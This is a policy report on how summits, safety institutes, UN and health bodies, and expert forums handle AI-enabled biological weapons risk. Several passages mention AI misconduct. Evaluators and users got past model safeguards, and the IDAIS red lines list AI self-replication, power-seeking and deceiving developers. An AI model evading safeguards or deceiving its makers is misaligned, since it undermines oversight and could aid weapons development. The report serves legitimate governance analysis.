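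Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part along with the European Union, and New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024. Russia and Iran, whose objections have slowed the Convention's talks, are not among these countries.

Six months later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was much more specific. Ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Convention and Resolution 1540, "in accordance with each state's obligations". That qualifier matters for Israel, which signed the statement but is not a party to the Convention. The passage on weapons covers only non-state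 actors, so it leaves out a government that uses a model in its own weapons programme.

The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, the levels at which a model's risk becomes severe unless someone reduces it. For biology, a threshold might be how much a model can help a novice before its developer must add safeguards. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

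Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed in Seoul. Mexico and New Zealand were new, while Brazil, China and Ireland, which had been at Bletchley, did not sign. Chinese officials took part in the safety discussions, according to the UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The release gives no reason for China's absence from the list. Sixteen companies made separate pledges at the same summit.

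The Paris statement of February 2025 contains nothing about biology, weapons or thresholds. It praises the earlier summits, notes the voluntary commitments made there and promises continued work on AI's risks to "information integrity" (AI Action Summit, 2025). Most of it concerns access to AI, energy, jobs and development. Fifty-eight countries, including China, India and France, signed it, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. Business Standard reported that Britain, which hosted the first summit, and the United States, where many leading developers are based, refused to sign.

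The United States and Britain returned to endorse the New Delhi declaration. The list published with the text (AI Impact Summit, 2026) has 89 endorsers, including China, Russia and Iran. The total had reached 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Nigeria and Türkiye, which had been at Bletchley, are not on the published list. On security, the declaration recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, whose use is also voluntary.

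The New Delhi declaration also encourages open-source AI applications "where appropriate" and wider access to the infrastructure for AI research. In biology, this could help laboratories in poorer countries study local diseases, but it could also give more people access to dual-use models. The declaration has no separate provision for such models.

The host's priorities probably explain much of the change. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasts India's emphasis on development with the earlier summits' emphasis on frontier risks. It counts Paris among those earlier summits, although the Paris text hardly fits that description. A larger membership also makes specific wording harder to agree on. Governments may still have been concerned about biology even when a declaration left it out. Five months before New Delhi, the United States had proposed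 using AI to verify compliance with the Convention.

### What the government institutes have tested

Britain launched the first AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, as a minister told Parliament. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of coordinating AI safety work. An International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November 2024. Its members, which do not include China or India, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

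The network's early joint tests examined testing methods and did not cover biology. In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on school mathematics and reading comprehension, and the American institute also tested it in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore at first measured 89.9% on the mathematics test, while the other two got about 95% and 96%. The teams compared their code and found that they had read the model's answers differently and set different limits on answer length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On reading comprehension, where the teams gave the model different instructions, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7.

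Those gaps matter for biology because a government relying on another's test needs to know that both would have measured the same thing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the network's next exercise, which was again about languages. Another exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks.

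The American and British AI Safety Institutes jointly tested a model's abilities in biology before its release, but they did so outside the network. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from November 2024, reports that on multiple-choice questions about biological research, the model did about as well as comparable models and, in most cases, significantly worse than human experts. It improved when the American team gave it bioinformatics software, and it sometimes beat the experts. In most cases, the American team could also use publicly available methods to get past the safeguards it tested.

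A month later, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* had similar results. Software tools again helped, especially with questions on DNA and protein sequences. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security assisted the American team.

Only the American team published biology results from the two exercises. The British institute withheld its own, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two teams agreed. That may have been prudent, since details of a model's biology capabilities could help someone misuse it. Both models are long out of date, and neither exercise measured what a person could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

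In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has since finished its first guide to good practice. The guide is for independent evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full ability and making results comparable. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide and several essays by member institutes.

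In one of these essays, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive details, such as test data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The three institutes found the cause of their disagreement over school mathematics by sharing code and reading each other's transcripts, which is much harder to do in biology, where governments want to keep some material secret.

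### A scientific report without recommendations

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a "State of the Science" report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It became the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

More than 30 people write the report, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior scientific advisers, to companies and civil society groups, and to the advisory panel that governments and international organisations nominate. The panel gives only technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues have full discretion over the content, so no government can remove a finding. In the science mechanism being negotiated for the Convention, by contrast, one state's objection could prevent a study from starting.

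The 2026 edition names China among the nominating countries but not the United States. The list follows the word "including", so it may be incomplete. The company reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose models the report assesses. The writers decide what to do with the reviewers' comments.

The report makes no policy recommendations because its purpose is to summarise evidence for policymakers. Its disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that support it. This probably makes it easier for governments with different approaches to regulation to take part. But it also means that the chapter on biological and chemical risks describes how strong the evidence is without advising ministers on whether to require safeguards.

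### Biological priorities in the Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government convened another group of experts in May 2026. The meeting led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in their individual capacities. They included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, of the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. The meeting therefore reached Chinese researchers outside the institute network.

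The contributors judged that models had overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests related to biological and chemical misuse, and that users could consistently get around the safeguards. For biological and chemical security, their research priorities are:

- studies of uplift, together with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk
- shared filters that keep weapons-relevant material out of training data
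- ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that retraining cannot easily restore it
- worldwide screening of supplies such as synthetic DNA

Two years after the Seoul ministers promised to work on thresholds, scientists still regarded them as a research problem, as the first item shows. Some of the delay is understandable, because a threshold for biology depends on knowing how test scores translate into real-world harm, and the laboratory trials have not settled that. The consensus is explicitly "not a policy document", so it does not specify who would set a threshold or what would happen when a model crossed it.

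Since the first Singapore meeting in 2025, the contributors have put more emphasis on protection after a model's release. They now treat society's resilience to misuse as a separate area of research, partly because open-weight models are only an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that estimate holds for biology, safeguards on a closed model may give defenders less than a year to prepare.

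### The United Nations

Trump made his proposal for AI verification on 23 September 2025. The Security Council debated AI the next day, and *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2025) provides an automatic transcript of the debate. On 25 September, a meeting on the new Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place at UN headquarters in New York. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes government and industry officials calling for more international scrutiny of the technology.

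At the Council, Secretary-General António Guterres presented the Global Dialogue and a new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as ways to connect science with policy and give every country a say. He also called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control and said that humans must make the decisions on nuclear weapons, according to UN News (2025).

The UN panel gives advice, and the Global Dialogue holds meetings. Both cover AI in general, so they have to divide their attention between biology and many other subjects. Bengio's team limited the 2026 edition of its report to emerging risks, partly to complement the UN panel, which it described as one of the bodies that consider broader matters such as human rights and privacy. If this division of labour continues, the more detailed assessment of AI and biology will come from outside the UN. That would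 be a loss for UN members with no nominee on Bengio's advisory panel.

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council. Such a briefing can influence governments but does not bind them. The Council could pass a binding resolution on AI, modelled on Resolution 1540, but the United States or China could veto it.

### Health bodies

The World Health Organization (WHO) has mostly addressed the problem through advice on research practice. In its guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences, it asks governments and others to reduce biological risks and oversee dual-use research, whether or not AI is involved. The WHO has also published guidance on large multi-modal models, which can handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. The more than 40 recommendations in that guidance are for governments, technology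 companies and the medical community, and mainly concern the proper use of AI in health rather than its use to make a weapon.

The Global Health Security Agenda's *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity*, from 2024, praises both documents. The Agenda is a partnership of nearly 70 countries with international organisations, NGOs and companies, and APP3 is its group on biosafety and biosecurity. The statement is more specific about biology than any of the summit declarations. It calls on countries to develop standard guidance for screening synthetic DNA and encourages suppliers everywhere to follow the American framework, so that they can sell to researchers with US government funding. This would use American research funding to influence foreign companies that American law may not cover.

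The statement also supports the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which the Convention's states parties were still arguing over in August 2026. An informal partnership can endorse such guidelines more easily because its members accept no legal duty by doing so. The statement has no deadline, budget or list of signatories.

The statement's six recommendations on AI come from a report by the non-profit NTI. They include safeguards on AI models, stronger controls where digital designs become physical, and an international "AI-Bio Forum". The statement shows that NTI's ideas had reached a partnership that includes many governments. It is much weaker evidence that those governments had come to the same conclusions on their own, or that they would have done anything differently without the statement.

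### Who has the power to do what

| Body | Power | Limit on biology |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Convene governments and issue voluntary declarations | Each host shapes the agenda, and the last two declarations omit biology. |
| Institute network | Compare methods and publish voluntary testing guidance | Its early joint tests did not cover biology. |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Advise on evidence | It recommends no policy. |
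| Singapore Consensus | Advise on research | It commits no government or company. |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Advise and convene | They cover AI in general. |
| Security Council | Bind all UN members | Five countries can veto, and Resolution 1540 does not require controls on AI models. |
| WHO | Advise, and set standards through guidance | Its guidance on life science research leaves implementation to others. |
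| Global Health Security Agenda | Convene and promote good practice | Its 2024 statement is voluntary. |
| The Convention | Bind its states parties | It bans the weapons but has no agreed way to check compliance. |

None of these bodies is currently responsible for deciding how much biological capability in an AI model is too much, and none can make a developer submit a model for testing before release. The American and British institutes tested the two 2024 models during a limited period of access. A country without such access has to rely on what others choose to publish.

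The gap in coverage is wider for biological AI models. The institutes' published biology tests covered general-purpose models, which are also the focus of Bengio's team. A university that releases a specialised genome model may never deal with any of the bodies in the table.

There is also no agreed place to send evidence of attempted misuse. A company that finds such evidence can tell its own government or publish a report, but none of these bodies has a standing duty to examine the evidence and warn other countries. The Singapore Consensus lists shared reporting of serious incidents among its priorities for cyber misuse, but not among those for biological and chemical security.

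## What have expert forums said, and who speaks in them?

Expert forums have asked for more specific measures against AI-enabled biological risk than governments have agreed to at any AI summit. In April 2026, for example, one group of scientists called for mandatory screening of DNA orders, government tests of AI models and limits on who can use the most dangerous biological capabilities. Few of the people who would have to carry out such measures have signed these statements. Of the 43 signatories of the AIxBio Global Forum's statement on AI and biology, one lists an AI developer as their employer and one lists a DNA maker.

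### How a meeting becomes a statement

A non-profit usually chooses the forum's subject, raises the money and decides whom to invite. The participants talk for a day or more, agree on a statement and sign it, and the organisers take it to officials. The choice of participants can matter as much as the discussion, since people who already agree reach consensus quickly.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings between mainly Chinese and Western scientists. On the first day of the Venice meeting in September 2024, participants discussed warning thresholds, safety institutes and verification, and turned those discussions into a consensus statement. Policymakers joined them on the second day to hear the proposals and plan how to advance them. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and a senior official of Singapore's media and telecoms regulator joined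 that day and also signed the statement. A forum's signatories may therefore include some of the people it hopes to persuade.

Organisers disclose different amounts about their funding. INHR named the charity that funded its dialogue. The Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI labs, but this policy doesn't identify who does fund it. NTI's web page on its AIxBio Global Forum names no funder. The Federation of American Scientists gives the most detail in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), its report on a roundtable in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, paid for the event, and one of its staff wrote one of the three background papers for participants, which is a way a funder can influence a discussion without editing the final text.

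Most people sign these statements in a personal capacity, with their employer's name listed for identification only. A company or university would probably want its lawyers and managers to review a text before endorsing it, whereas an employee can decide alone. Forums can therefore collect well-known names quickly, but an Anthropic researcher's signature does not commit Anthropic to anything. Some institutions refuse to endorse anything. Experts from the Center for a New American Security helped draft INHR's recommendations, but the centre is not listed as a supporter because it has a policy against institutional endorsements.

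### How NTI built the AIxBio Global Forum

In 2023, NTI's report *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* recommended an international forum on AI and biology, which NTI then set up. More than 25 biosecurity professionals, AI experts and policymakers attended the first meeting, held online on 10–11 April 2024. According to NTI, they included people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from multilateral institutions, and from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States.

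Participants spent the meeting discussing the forum's scope, structure and first priorities. They noted that no global platform existed for sharing good practice on AI and biology, and they wanted countries without advanced AI to take part. One participant said that AI's benefits will require investment, but its risks will arise without it.

At another meeting, participants responded to an NTI white paper with advice on how to run the forum. NTI recommended the forum, drafted its design and convened it, and two NTI staff members later signed the statement. This is a normal way to start an institution, but it makes the forum's existence weak evidence of independent demand for one.

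The forum now has more than 25 members. Those who have agreed to be listed publicly include people from Google DeepMind, the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, RAND and Tianjin University. Two working groups, one on biological design tools and the other on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations, send their results to the full forum for discussion. Teran wrote in *Risky Business* that the two groups' meetings one autumn drew more than 50 experts in total, some from major AI companies.

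### What the signatories warned about

The AIxBio Global Forum's *Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* came out in July 2025 with 40 signatories. Besides the familiar worries about easier and more harmful attacks, they warned that AI could weaken defences, a risk many discussions leave out. AI could help someone evade disease surveillance, defeat medical treatments or get around synthesis screening. Weaker defences could make biological weapons look more useful to a potential attacker.

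In the signatories' most damaging scenario, a sophisticated group uses AI to design a biological agent more dangerous than anything in nature and then releases it. The harm could match that of COVID-19 or far exceed it. The signatories thought this might be feasible "within the next few years" without sufficient guardrails, but stressed that the timing was uncertain.

The statement treats AI-written viral genomes as a future possibility. The phage genomes that *Science* published thirteen months later fall far short of the statement's scenario, but they show that models have moved from single molecules to whole genomes, as the signatories expected.

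### Who signed it

By July 2026 the statement's list of names had grown to 43, according to the copy on NTI's website. NTI invites readers to ask to be added, but only three names had been added in a year: Sigrid Bratlie of the Norwegian think tank Langsikt, Santanu Dasgupta of 4NBIO, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The largest group, 21 people, listed non-profits, think tanks, funders or consultancies as their employers. Another 15 listed universities or research institutes. Anjali Gopal of Anthropic is the only one from an AI developer, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience is the only one from a DNA maker. Two work for government agencies, one in Nigeria and one in Britain, that promote research and do not regulate AI developers. The remaining three are Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand; Steph Guerra, who listed her former White House post; and Jonas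 Sandbrink, who signed "In Personal Capacity" without naming an employer.

About half the signatories (21) work in North America, nearly all of them in the United States. Roughly nine work in Asia (four of them in China), six in Europe, four in Africa and one in Argentina. The rest are Clark and Sandbrink. These figures are approximate because several organisations operate in more than one country. No signatory lists an affiliation in Russia or Iran.

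The signatories also differ from the forum's membership. Of the 19 members on the public list, 13 signed the statement. The six who did not include Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind and Sella Nevo of RAND. They may have joined later, or their employers may discourage staff from signing public statements, so the missing signatures do not show that they disagreed. But the statement does not show that every member agreed with it either, and Google DeepMind's seat in the forum does not show that the company supports the text.

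### What they asked for and what NTI asked for

The signatories make only one request, in the statement's last sentence. They ask governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches". They name no law, agency, budget or deadline, and they do not mention the Convention, although many of them work on biological weapons policy. The wording is broad enough that an AI company and a regulator could both accept it and still disagree about what to do in practice.

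The specific proposals appear in the accompanying announcement, NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, as NTI's own recommendations:

- Governments and private funders should pay for research on guardrails for biological AI tools.
- Funders of life science should take biosafety and biosecurity into account when they award grants, and work with the Bio Funders Compact, an agreement among research funders.
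- Governments should spread good practice through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives as it develops.

The signatories accepted the description of the risk and the general call, but they did not sign these three proposals. Because the list of experts and the list of actions are on the same website, a reader could easily make the mistake of thinking that George Church of Harvard or Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University had endorsed new regulations. NTI gained broad support by keeping its proposals separate, but the signatures therefore don't show how many of the experts would back them.

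### From a statement to regular monitoring

In 2026 the forum began publishing horizon scans, which are periodic reviews of new capabilities. The main conclusion of the winter 2025–26 scan, published in March, was that the next 18 months would probably determine whether voluntary company practices, evaluation methods and international coordination could keep up with the technology. That period ends around September 2027, the same year as the Convention's next review conference.

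The spring scan was less alarming. It reported steady, incremental progress in biological tools, including better protein design. It also found that coding agents had matured, which makes computational biology easier for people with less training, and that AI companies were investing heavily in the life sciences. Regular scans can record slow changes that a single statement would miss. They could also supply the evidence for the "if-then" strategy that the National Academies recommended, although no government has agreed to act when a scan reports a particular advance.

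NTI also started a working group with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, on how to test AI models for biological capabilities. The participants come from organisations that develop or run such tests in China, the EU, Britain and the United States, according to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026). Some differences between their results may have little to do with the models. For instance, a model can score differently on "high" reasoning effort than on "max", and evaluators do not always report which setting they used.

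The group distinguishes three kinds of study that people often confuse:

- Capability evaluations estimate what a model or a complete system can do.
- Safeguard evaluations test whether controls stop harmful help under particular conditions.
- Uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who do not.

If a model refuses every dangerous request, that is evidence that its safeguards work, but it doesn't show what the model could do without them. A poor score on a capability test is reassuring only if the test could have detected the ability and the evaluators tried hard enough to draw it out. How much an uplift study such as the Active Site trial can show depends on who took part, what they had to do and whether the trial was large enough to detect a useful difference. These three kinds of evidence don't measure biological risk directly. To assess the risk, an evaluator also needs to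 work out who might attack, how they would do it and which obstacle the AI would remove.

The participants plan to write a common reporting template and to run an exercise in which each of them applies the same finding to decisions about safeguards, deployment and release. If their decisions differ, the group will try to work out whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or tolerate different levels of risk. Governments need to know the reason, because more data would not settle a dispute about how much risk to accept.

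Participants join the group by invitation, and NTI does not publish the membership list. The group follows the Chatham House Rule, so participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. They may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and they may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards or unpublished test questions.

Such rules probably make it easier for evaluators from rival countries to meet, since nobody has to share company secrets or sensitive biological information. But they also stop members from exchanging unpublished code and transcripts, as the government institutes did to resolve their disagreement over a mathematics test. Outsiders also cannot check whether the people setting the reporting standards work for the companies whose models are being tested. The group will not certify models or decide on their release, which limits the harm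 a hidden conflict of interest could do.

### The red line agreed in Beijing

The AIxBio forum brings together biologists and AI specialists, while IDAIS participants come mainly from AI. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science.

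The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as partner. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* reports that 24 experts signed a statement with five red lines, or things that AI systems should never do or enable: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving their makers.

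Under the weapons red line, no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or to violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, as Silicon UK quoted it. The line concerns what a model makes possible, so a developer could cross it before anyone misused the model. It covers governments as well as terrorists, unlike the weapons passage that ministers adopted in Seoul two months later. The word "substantially" is difficult to apply, because an evaluator would have to decide how much additional help is enough, for whom and compared with what.

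The Beijing signatories that IDAIS lists include the heads of two Chinese AI companies, Zhipu AI and RealAI, and ByteDance's head of research, but no one from an American AI developer. On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. IDAIS, which organised the meeting, writes that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but records no commitment.

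The Venice meeting six months later dealt with enforcement. IT-Online's *Scientists call for global AI action to avert catastrophe* (2024) describes proposals for national authorities to register models and collect incident reports. Developers of models above a set capability level would have to make a convincing case for safety before deployment, subject to independent audit. The participants also wanted research on how one state could verify another's claims about AI safety. IDAIS then met in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss deception by AI systems.

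### London's priorities for biology

IDAIS returned to biology at a meeting of scientists at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, hosted by the Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from the institute that Zhang founded, reproduces the statement in English and Chinese. It says that the participants drafted and signed the text together and names Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Russell, but gives no full list of signatories. None of the people IDAIS lists as signatories of its earlier statements gives an affiliation with a biology or biosecurity institution, and readers cannot tell from the published text whether such experts took part in London.

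The statement is mainly a warning about cyberattacks, which the signatories considered imminent, with biological misuse "not far behind". They addressed states in general and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

The signatories' summary of the biological evidence is mostly accurate but somewhat alarmist. They wrote that by mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. The Active Site trial does suggest this, but they left out its null result on the core tasks. They also wrote that models had generated "novel viable organisms", presumably meaning the phages, although many biologists do not count viruses as organisms.

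The statement has six main priorities for biology.

The signatories first recommended that developers combine several safeguards, because they considered current ones fragile and easy to bypass. These safeguards would include filtering the training data, teaching models to refuse harmful requests, watching for misuse and checking users' identities. For closed models, they emphasized the need for classifiers (programs that flag suspicious conversations) that can better tell legitimate researchers from attackers. They wanted governments to fund the research and help companies share what works. Combining safeguards is reasonable when no single one is reliable, but the statement doesn't include a test for deciding when the combination is good enough.

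The signatories also wanted only validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, to have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets until broader defences mature. The text does not specify who would do the vetting or whether an institution approved in one country would count in another. A laboratory in a poorer country could be denied a model it legitimately needs because no recognised body can vouch for the laboratory, which could add to the Convention's dispute over export denials.

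For open-weight models, the signatories proposed removing high-consequence biological knowledge from the data before training and publishing the filtering software for others to use. They also proposed that governments help secure the most worrying pathogen datasets from people who wanted to restore that knowledge. They said filtering might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities but conceded that it is not a lasting solution by itself, which fits the evidence that further training can partly restore the removed knowledge.

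The signatories wanted the governments of leading AI countries to develop their own ability to test whether models help experts or non-experts misuse biology. Oversight would have tiers, modelled on the biosafety levels that set the precautions laboratories take with each pathogen. Authorities would get early access to models that might give users dangerous abilities, so that developers would not judge the risk alone. The analogy with biosafety levels is imperfect, because biosafety officers usually know which pathogen they are dealing with, while an evaluator would have to infer a model's danger from tests that experts still dispute. The signatories did not say that an authority could block a release.

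Their firmest demand was that governments make synthesis screening comprehensive and mandatory "as an immediate priority". They also asked countries to coordinate and to build on their existing rules. Screening works regardless of which AI model an attacker used, and coordination would make it harder for customers refused in one country to order from another.

The final priority is defence. Governments would invest in detecting, containing and responding to AI-enabled biological threats, especially in regions where weak biosecurity leaves everyone more vulnerable. The signatories mentioned air filtration, protective equipment, antiviral drugs and disease surveillance, all of which would also help in a natural epidemic. They also said that defensive research should avoid advancing offensive capabilities. They did not propose a budget or say who should pay for defences in countries that cannot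 afford them.

The statement is weaker on biology than on cyberattacks in one respect. For cyber capabilities, the signatories wanted thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, backed by a legal compact as well as voluntary commitments. They made no such request for biology, where they wanted only screening to be mandatory. This may be because they expected dangerous biological capabilities to develop more slowly. But they also argued that preparation should come before dangerous capabilities emerge, which supports setting biological thresholds early.

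### A call with a deadline

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* around the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on enforceable red lines for AI by the end of 2026. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed at the launch (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*). More than 300 prominent individuals and 90 organisations have now signed.

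AI company staff are more visible in this call than in the AIxBio statement. The individual signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, signed as an organisation. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had not signed when Jackson wrote, although both had backed an earlier statement that called AI risk a global priority. Jackson noted that the new call, unlike the earlier statement, asked for binding rules.

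The call mentions engineered pandemics as a risk but contains no red line on biology. The campaign's explanatory notes give as an example a ban on deploying AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions. The organisers do not endorse this or any other specific line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The example would need revision, because those conventions bind states, not AI systems, and "facilitate" could cover a chatbot that explains basic microbiology. The Beijing wording is also vague, but it does exclude trivial help.

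The call asks for an agreement by the end of 2026, but by then the campaign's suggested steps would have produced only a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them, and a treaty would come later. The organisers had also hoped governments would endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but the declaration there favoured voluntary measures instead.

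The campaign reports holding six workshops in five countries within six months of the launch, and contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries. It says the same six kinds of risk, including help with biological and other unconventional weapons, came up independently at each workshop. This is limited evidence of agreement because the campaign convened the workshops. The organisers also list US Vice President Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his government's refusal to sign even the voluntary Paris statement.

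### Meetings that produced no joint call

Some organisers bring experts together without asking them to sign anything. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies convened more than 100 people at the Asilomar conference grounds in California on 8–9 April 2026 to discuss how AI affects nuclear and biological weapons. They came from universities, think tanks, national laboratories, governments and the AI industry. Biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975.

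The meeting led to seven principles and an "Asilomar Process" to develop practical safeguards. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that companies are often first to notice a new capability but need weapons experts to judge whether it creates a real danger. They therefore want a standing forum where both groups decide which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. They also observe that companies have often stopped short of restricting their own commercially valuable models. This is a good reason to include outsiders in these decisions, but a forum without authority over the companies would still depend on their willingness to follow its advice.

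The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, held a roundtable in Washington on 12 June 2025 with more than 50 people from universities, industry and government. They included staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan, both Democrats. The organisers' report, published in January 2026, describes where participants agreed and where they disagreed.

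Participants broadly agreed that AI was changing biological risk and that governments could reduce the risk now through several layers of defence. They differed on how soon the danger would matter and where it lay, with several emphasising chatbots and others specialised biological tools. Some expected AI to speed up dangerous research, but others replied that variable experiments, poor data and the need for tacit knowledge still hold biology back. The report concludes that many of the most serious routes to harm "remain speculative".

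To show how slowly evidence reaches policymakers, one participant said that research that shaped policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Participants suggested publishing general findings while sharing sensitive details through protected channels. The report also describes BioWatch, an American programme meant to detect biological attacks in cities. Naturally occurring microbes often set off false alarms, which undermined trust in the system. Governments that followed the advice from London to invest in detection would have to avoid the same problem.

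The report ends with five policy options, including a permanent American programme to measure uplift and stronger synthesis screening. It states that no participant necessarily endorses any of them. Campaigners therefore cannot use it to claim that 50 experts want a particular law, but a legislator may find it more informative than a consensus statement because it shows which claims are still in dispute.

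The same people speak in several of these forums. Bengio, Yao and Yi Zeng have all signed the AIxBio statement, the Red Lines call and at least one IDAIS statement, and Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*. The Red Lines campaign cites the Beijing statement as evidence of scientific consensus. Governments should therefore not treat these texts as entirely independent judgements. Other experts have issued texts on narrower subjects, including commitments by protein designers in 2024, a proposal in *Science* on pathogen data, a US–Chinese joint statement and an open letter on DNA synthesis in June 2026.

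The table compares the texts and meetings described above. The last column lists what the organisers or participants did next, not whether any government adopted the proposals.

| Text or meeting | Signatories | Addressee | Most specific demand | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | Governments and AI developers | No AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. | None | Venice meeting on enforcement, September 2024 |
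| Federation of American Scientists roundtable, June 2025 | None; over 50 took part | Mainly the US government | A permanent programme to measure uplift, as an option | None | Report, January 2026 |
| AIxBio Global Forum, July 2025 | 40, later 43 | Governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society | Develop governance mechanisms and technical guardrails. | None | Horizon scans and a working group on evaluation, 2026 |
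| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Over 200 at launch, later over 300 | Governments | An international agreement on enforceable red lines | End of 2026 | Six workshops and contact with diplomats |
| Asilomar, 8–9 April 2026 | None; over 100 took part | AI companies, governments and international organisations | A standing forum of developers and security experts | None | The Asilomar Process |
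| IDAIS, London, 17–19 April 2026 | No full list in Tsinghua AIR's account | States, especially the United States and China | Comprehensive and mandatory synthesis screening | No date; "immediate priority" | Publication in English and Chinese |

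## How do American and Chinese experts work together on this?

American and Chinese biosecurity experts have been meeting in a private dialogue since April 2024. In February 2026 the dialogue's two organisers jointly called for mandatory synthesis screening. Seven months later the two governments announced their own dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither announcement mentions biology.

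### What private talks can and cannot do

In a Track II dialogue, non-officials from two or more countries, many of them former officials, discuss matters that their governments also deal with. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations describes a typical case in *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*, an off-the-record meeting of former officials and experts in Guizhou in October 2025. A serving diplomat speaks under instructions, and the other side may hold him to any concession he makes. A retired diplomat can admit a weakness in his country's position or suggest a compromise, and his government can disown the idea if it is poorly received.

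For the same reason, the participants' agreements do not bind their governments. Participants can suggest ideas to people at home, but they cannot pass laws or promise that anyone else will.

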